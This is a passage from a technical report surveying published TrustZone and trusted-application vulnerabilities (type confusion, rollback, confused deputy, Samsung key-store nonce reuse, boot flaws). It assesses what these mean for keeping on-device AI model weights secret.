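Qualcomm accounted for 92 of the 124 entries and all but one of the critical ones. Cerdeira and colleagues warn against concluding that Qualcomm's software was the least secure, because the company may have reported flaws more diligently. OP-TEE's record supports that warning, since it had only three entries in the catalogue but the researchers found 36 more problems in its public source code. Outsiders can't check the other suppliers' closed code in the same way, so those systems may also have had many flaws that never reached the catalogue.

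The study divides the causes into architecture, implementation and hardware. The hardware problems include the side channels described earlier. The architectural problems were mostly missing safeguards. For example, ordinary operating systems load programs at random addresses so an attacker can't predict where anything is in memory. Four of the five systems didn't do this for trusted applications, and the fifth, Qualcomm's, allowed only about 500 positions.

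Implementation errors were the largest group, and nearly two thirds of them were failures to check inputs properly.

| Programming error | Reports |
| --- | --- |
| Unchecked input in a trusted application | 62 |
| Unchecked input in the trusted operating system's kernel | 52 |
| Unchecked input in start-up software | 5 |
| Unchecked input in the secure monitor | 2 |
| Mistakes in memory protection, device settings or security functions | 51 |
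| Conflicts between programs running at once, and software side channels | 15 |

Architectural and implementation flaws often occurred together. Qualcomm's system let any trusted application access any part of normal-world memory, including the Linux kernel's. An attacker who exploited an input-handling error in Widevine, a trusted application that protects films, could therefore take over Android too. Widevine accepted 70 commands, many of which handled complicated media data.

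Suppliers have changed much of this software since 2018, so the figures describe older versions. Some of the underlying causes have lasted longer. *Building Trust for Smart Connected Devices*, a 2021 review, lists closed code, missing safeguards, hardware shared between the secure and normal worlds, and a lack of tools for auditing trusted applications as causes.

### A number mistaken for an address

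Since at least 2016, trusted applications have repeatedly failed to check the type of their input. Busch, Mao and Payer, in *GlobalConfusion* (2024), trace this error to the design of GlobalPlatform's standard interface. A client sends each command with up to four parameters. Each parameter can be a number or the location of a buffer, and either one is stored in the same bytes. The client states which type it is sending, and the trusted application is supposed to check that this is the type it expects.

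The standard left that check to each application's developer. If the developer forgot it, an attacker could send a number that the application would use as a memory address. Suppose a trusted application that runs a speech model has a command for copying its settings to the client. Without the check, an attacker might get it to copy the weights instead. In many cases the same mistake also lets an attacker take control of the application by changing its memory.

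Busch and colleagues wrote a program that finds trusted applications that lack the check, and ran it on 14,777 files from phones, many of them versions or copies of the same applications. Of 131 distinct applications that used the GlobalPlatform interface, 33 lacked the check in at least one version. Nine of these flaws were already public, and manufacturers had fixed another ten without announcing them. The other 14 were new and still present in the latest versions. The count leaves out recent applications from Huawei and Sony, which encrypt their firmware.

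One of the 14, CVE-2023-32835, was in a MediaTek application for installing keys on Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo phones. MediaTek has fixed the flaw, which affects firmware from before November 2023.

The researchers also proposed a general fix. When an application starts, it would declare which kinds of parameter each command accepts, and the software around it would reject anything else. If a developer forgot a declaration, the command would fail instead of exposing memory. They added this to OP-TEE in 427 lines of code. GlobalPlatform has since adopted their suggestion to make the check explicit, but developers still have to update their existing applications.

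### Old versions that still load

A fix protects a phone only if the phone also blocks the old version. Many phones keep trusted applications as files in Android's ordinary storage, where an attacker who controls Android can replace one with an older version that still has a valid signature. To prevent this, the phone needs a version counter for each application, like the one that protects start-up software.

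Busch, Mao and Payer, in *Spill the TeA* (2024), checked whether phone makers use such counters. They took 35,541 trusted application files from 1,330 firmware releases for 51 phone models and looked for versions with any of 37 known flaws. On 29 of the 51 models, the newest firmware would still accept at least one flawed version.

| Phone maker | Models studied | Models that accept a known flawed version |
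| --- | --- | --- |
| Samsung | 22 | 16 |
| Xiaomi | 9 | 4 |
| Oppo | 9 | 5 |
| Vivo | 7 | 4 |
| Transsion | 4 | 0 |

Transsion's figure is zero because the researchers had no publicly known flaws in its applications to look for, so it doesn't show that its phones block old versions. Samsung was the only one of the five that used counters to block flawed versions, and it often did so late. When it raised a counter after finding a flaw, the update came an average of 99 days after the flaw became public.

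The researchers then tried loading old versions on fully updated phones. On a Samsung Galaxy S9, a Galaxy S10 and a Xiaomi Redmi 9A, they loaded all 21 flawed applications they expected to work and made 15 of them crash. Crashes are weaker evidence than stolen data, but the researchers also gained control of what one application on the S10 and one on the Redmi executed. The Redmi even accepted an application that Xiaomi had never shipped on that model.

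Raising a counter can also help attackers if a manufacturer does it on only some phones. Samsung blocked an old film-protection application on the Galaxy A10 but not on the S10, A40 or S20, which used the same underlying code. Anyone who noticed the change could infer that the old version had a serious flaw and exploit it on the other models.

Samsung told Busch and colleagues that it blocks old versions on phones released after the Galaxy S22, but that it can't add this protection to the older phones in their report. Google's Pixel 6 and later phones avoid the problem by using Trusty, which doesn't load separate application files.

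A model vendor has to worry about other companies' old applications as well as its own. Attestation may not help much, because an attacker could load a flawed application after the phone passes the check.

### From one application to the whole secure world

The attack on the Xiaomi phone, which the same research group describes in *Not To Be Trusted* (2025), shows how these failures combine. The researchers gained control of Android on an ordinary Redmi Note 11S by registering for developer access, waiting a week and unlocking the phone, which any determined owner could do.

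They then loaded the old version of MediaTek's key-installing application, which the phone accepted despite the 2023 fix. Through that application they could use a memory service allowed to open any physical memory, which gave them access to every other trusted application and to the secure monitor. To demonstrate this, they made the phone accept any PIN and copied a key that protects films.

An attacker with that access could have read any model in the phone's secure world. The other designs in this report, TZ-LLM, FlexServe and ASGARD, would not have stopped them because they all trust the secure monitor.

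The phone's trusted operating system was a microkernel, a design meant to limit such damage by giving each program only the rights it needs. The design failed because the key-installing application had rights it should not have had. Correcting those rights would not have been enough, since the researchers also found a memory error in a storage service through which an attacker could reach the same memory.

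In a summary of their conference talk, *Not To Be Trusted*, the researchers claim more broadly that on most devices, an attacker who controls Android's kernel can choose among several known flaws to take over a trusted application. The *Spill the TeA* figures broadly support this, though its 51 device models do not cover the whole market. Taking over the entire secure world usually requires at least one more flaw.

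### Reading normal memory for an attacker

Trusted applications often work directly on data in normal memory, for example to decrypt a film without copying it first. But they have no information about which memory Linux has assigned to each app. A malicious app can therefore supply an address that belongs to another app, or to Linux itself. The trusted application can access that memory, so it may read or change the data there on the malicious app's behalf. Security researchers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy.

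Linux tries to check addresses before passing them to the secure world, but each trusted application has its own command format, so Linux often can't tell which numbers in a command are addresses. In *BOOMERANG*, Machiry, Gustafson and colleagues (2017) found versions of this flaw in systems from Qualcomm, Trustonic, Huawei and OP-TEE. They built two working attacks on commercial systems, one that read any normal memory and another that gave an ordinary app full control of Android. In OP-TEE, one client could reach a buffer that another client was sharing with the secure world. OP-TEE's developers fixed the problems promptly.

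Trusted operating systems normally reject addresses in secure memory, so this flaw alone does not expose a model stored there. It could be more serious for FlexServe and ASGARD, because the page tables that hide their weights from Linux do not restrict the secure world. An attacker might therefore be able to use a trusted application with this flaw to read the hidden weights.

Machiry and colleagues proposed that the secure world check with Linux whether an app is entitled to use an address. This would protect Android from a malicious app, but it would not protect a hidden model from an owner who controls Linux, because the owner could make Linux approve any request.

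### Misused cryptography in Samsung's key store

Android's key store lets apps use cryptographic keys without seeing them. On Samsung phones, a trusted application encrypts each key and gives the app only the encrypted copy to store. The trusted application uses AES-GCM, a standard encryption method that generates a stream of secret numbers from a key and a starting value, then combines the stream with the data. The starting value must never repeat with the same key.

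Suppose, for simplicity, that the application encrypts data by adding a secret number from the stream. If the secret number is 7 and the data is 5, the encrypted result is 12. If the application uses the same stream to encrypt a 2 that the attacker supplied, the result is 9. The attacker subtracts 2 from 9 to find the 7, then subtracts 7 from 12 to find the 5.

*Trust Dies in Darkness* (Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool, 2022) found that the Galaxy S9 let the caller choose the starting value used to encrypt keys. An attacker who controlled Android could reuse a value and recover protected keys. The S10, S20 and S21 added randomness that prevented this, but they still supported the S9's older format, which an attacker could request. The flaws affected about 100 million phones. Samsung stopped callers from choosing the value in August 2021 and removed the older format from the later phones that October.

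An attacker could have stolen a model's key that an app developer kept in this store, even though TrustZone's memory isolation was working. The flaw also undermined attestation, because an attacker could extract a key that the phone had correctly certified as created in its secure world. Shakevsky and colleagues used this to defeat a Google system that lets a server send secret keys to a phone's key store. The same attack would have worked against a vendor that sent its model key this way.

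Samsung had not published its design, so the researchers had to reconstruct it from the phones' software. They argue that manufacturers should use open, proven standards for this kind of cryptography, so that outsiders can find such mistakes earlier.

### Flaws in start-up code

Once a chip is sold, a software update can't fix flaws in the read-only code that begins secure boot. Cerdeira and colleagues describe one such flaw, CVE-2017-7932, in NXP's i.MX processors. It was in the code that reads digital certificates while a device checks its start-up software. A specially made certificate could overflow the memory set aside for it, letting an attacker replace the trusted operating system.

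Start-up software can also fail in simpler ways. On Amlogic's S905 chip, one start-up program checked that the next had not been damaged but did not check who had signed it, so an attacker could alter the software and then make the damage check pass again.

Permanent flaws are still being found. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Apple users told to watch out for 'unpatchable' iPhone security issues*, reported one that requires physical access and is very difficult to exploit. Those conditions protect most people whose phones are stolen or briefly left unattended, but they protect a model vendor less because the phone's owner has unlimited physical access.

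A vendor can't count on attestation to reveal such an attack. Cerdeira and colleagues point out that TrustZone has no hardware for reporting what software a device is running, so secure-world software has to produce the report. An attacker who replaced that software at start-up might be able to make it report whatever the vendor expects. Withholding models from chips with known boot flaws is safer than relying on attestation.

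### What a model adds to the risk

Trusted applications already make up most of the secure world's code on some phones. On a Galaxy S7, Cerdeira and colleagues found about 5 megabytes of trusted application code, compared with 350 kilobytes for the trusted operating system and secure monitor together. Running a model in the secure world adds another application, probably a large one.

In TZ-LLM, the trusted application contains llama.cpp, which handles prompts from the normal world. An attacker who found a prompt that triggered a memory error in llama.cpp might be able to read the weights without breaking into the trusted operating system.

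The code's exposure to attack depends on the input it accepts. An image classifier needs only a fixed number of colour values, so the app can decompress a photo in the normal world, and the trusted application has little to check beyond the size. Text for a language model varies in length and has to be split into tokens, which takes more code. Model files also have complicated formats, but an attacker can't easily exploit them if the trusted application verifies each file before parsing it. None of the studies above examined inference software, so their flaw rates may not apply to it.

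The model's code also puts the phone's other secrets at risk. Bayerl and colleagues describe the isolation between trusted applications as rather weak. On a phone like the Redmi, a flaw in a photo app's model could have exposed payment keys, so a manufacturer has good reason to refuse even an honest vendor's model.

### Limiting the damage

TZ-LLM is designed to limit the damage from a flaw in the model's code. Its small NPU driver has few privileges, and the NPU can access only the memory set aside for protected jobs. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker who took over the model's application could not read other applications or the trusted operating system, either directly or through the NPU.

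This design is sensible, but the paper supports it with analysis, and its experiments measure only speed. The design also requires the trusted operating system to enforce every restriction correctly. The Redmi's microkernel was supposed to keep applications apart too, but one service with excessive rights broke that separation. TZ-LLM's advantage is that its trusted operating system is small and the design adds very little to it, so there is less privileged code where such a mistake could occur.

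Offline Model Guard runs each model in its own protected area outside the secure world, so a flaw in the model's code doesn't expose fingerprints or payment keys, and a malicious application in one protected area can't read the others. The design protects the model less well than it protects the rest of the phone, because secure-world software sets up the barrier, and an attacker who took over the most privileged parts of that software could remove it.

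Developers could also prevent many of these flaws by switching programming languages. According to *Spill the TeA*, trusted applications on all the major phone systems are written in C or C++, languages in which a small mistake can let an attacker overwrite memory. Other researchers have proposed Rust, which prevents most such mistakes automatically. But rewriting a large inference program in Rust would take considerable work, and Rust would not have prevented Samsung's repeated starting values or made phones reject old software.
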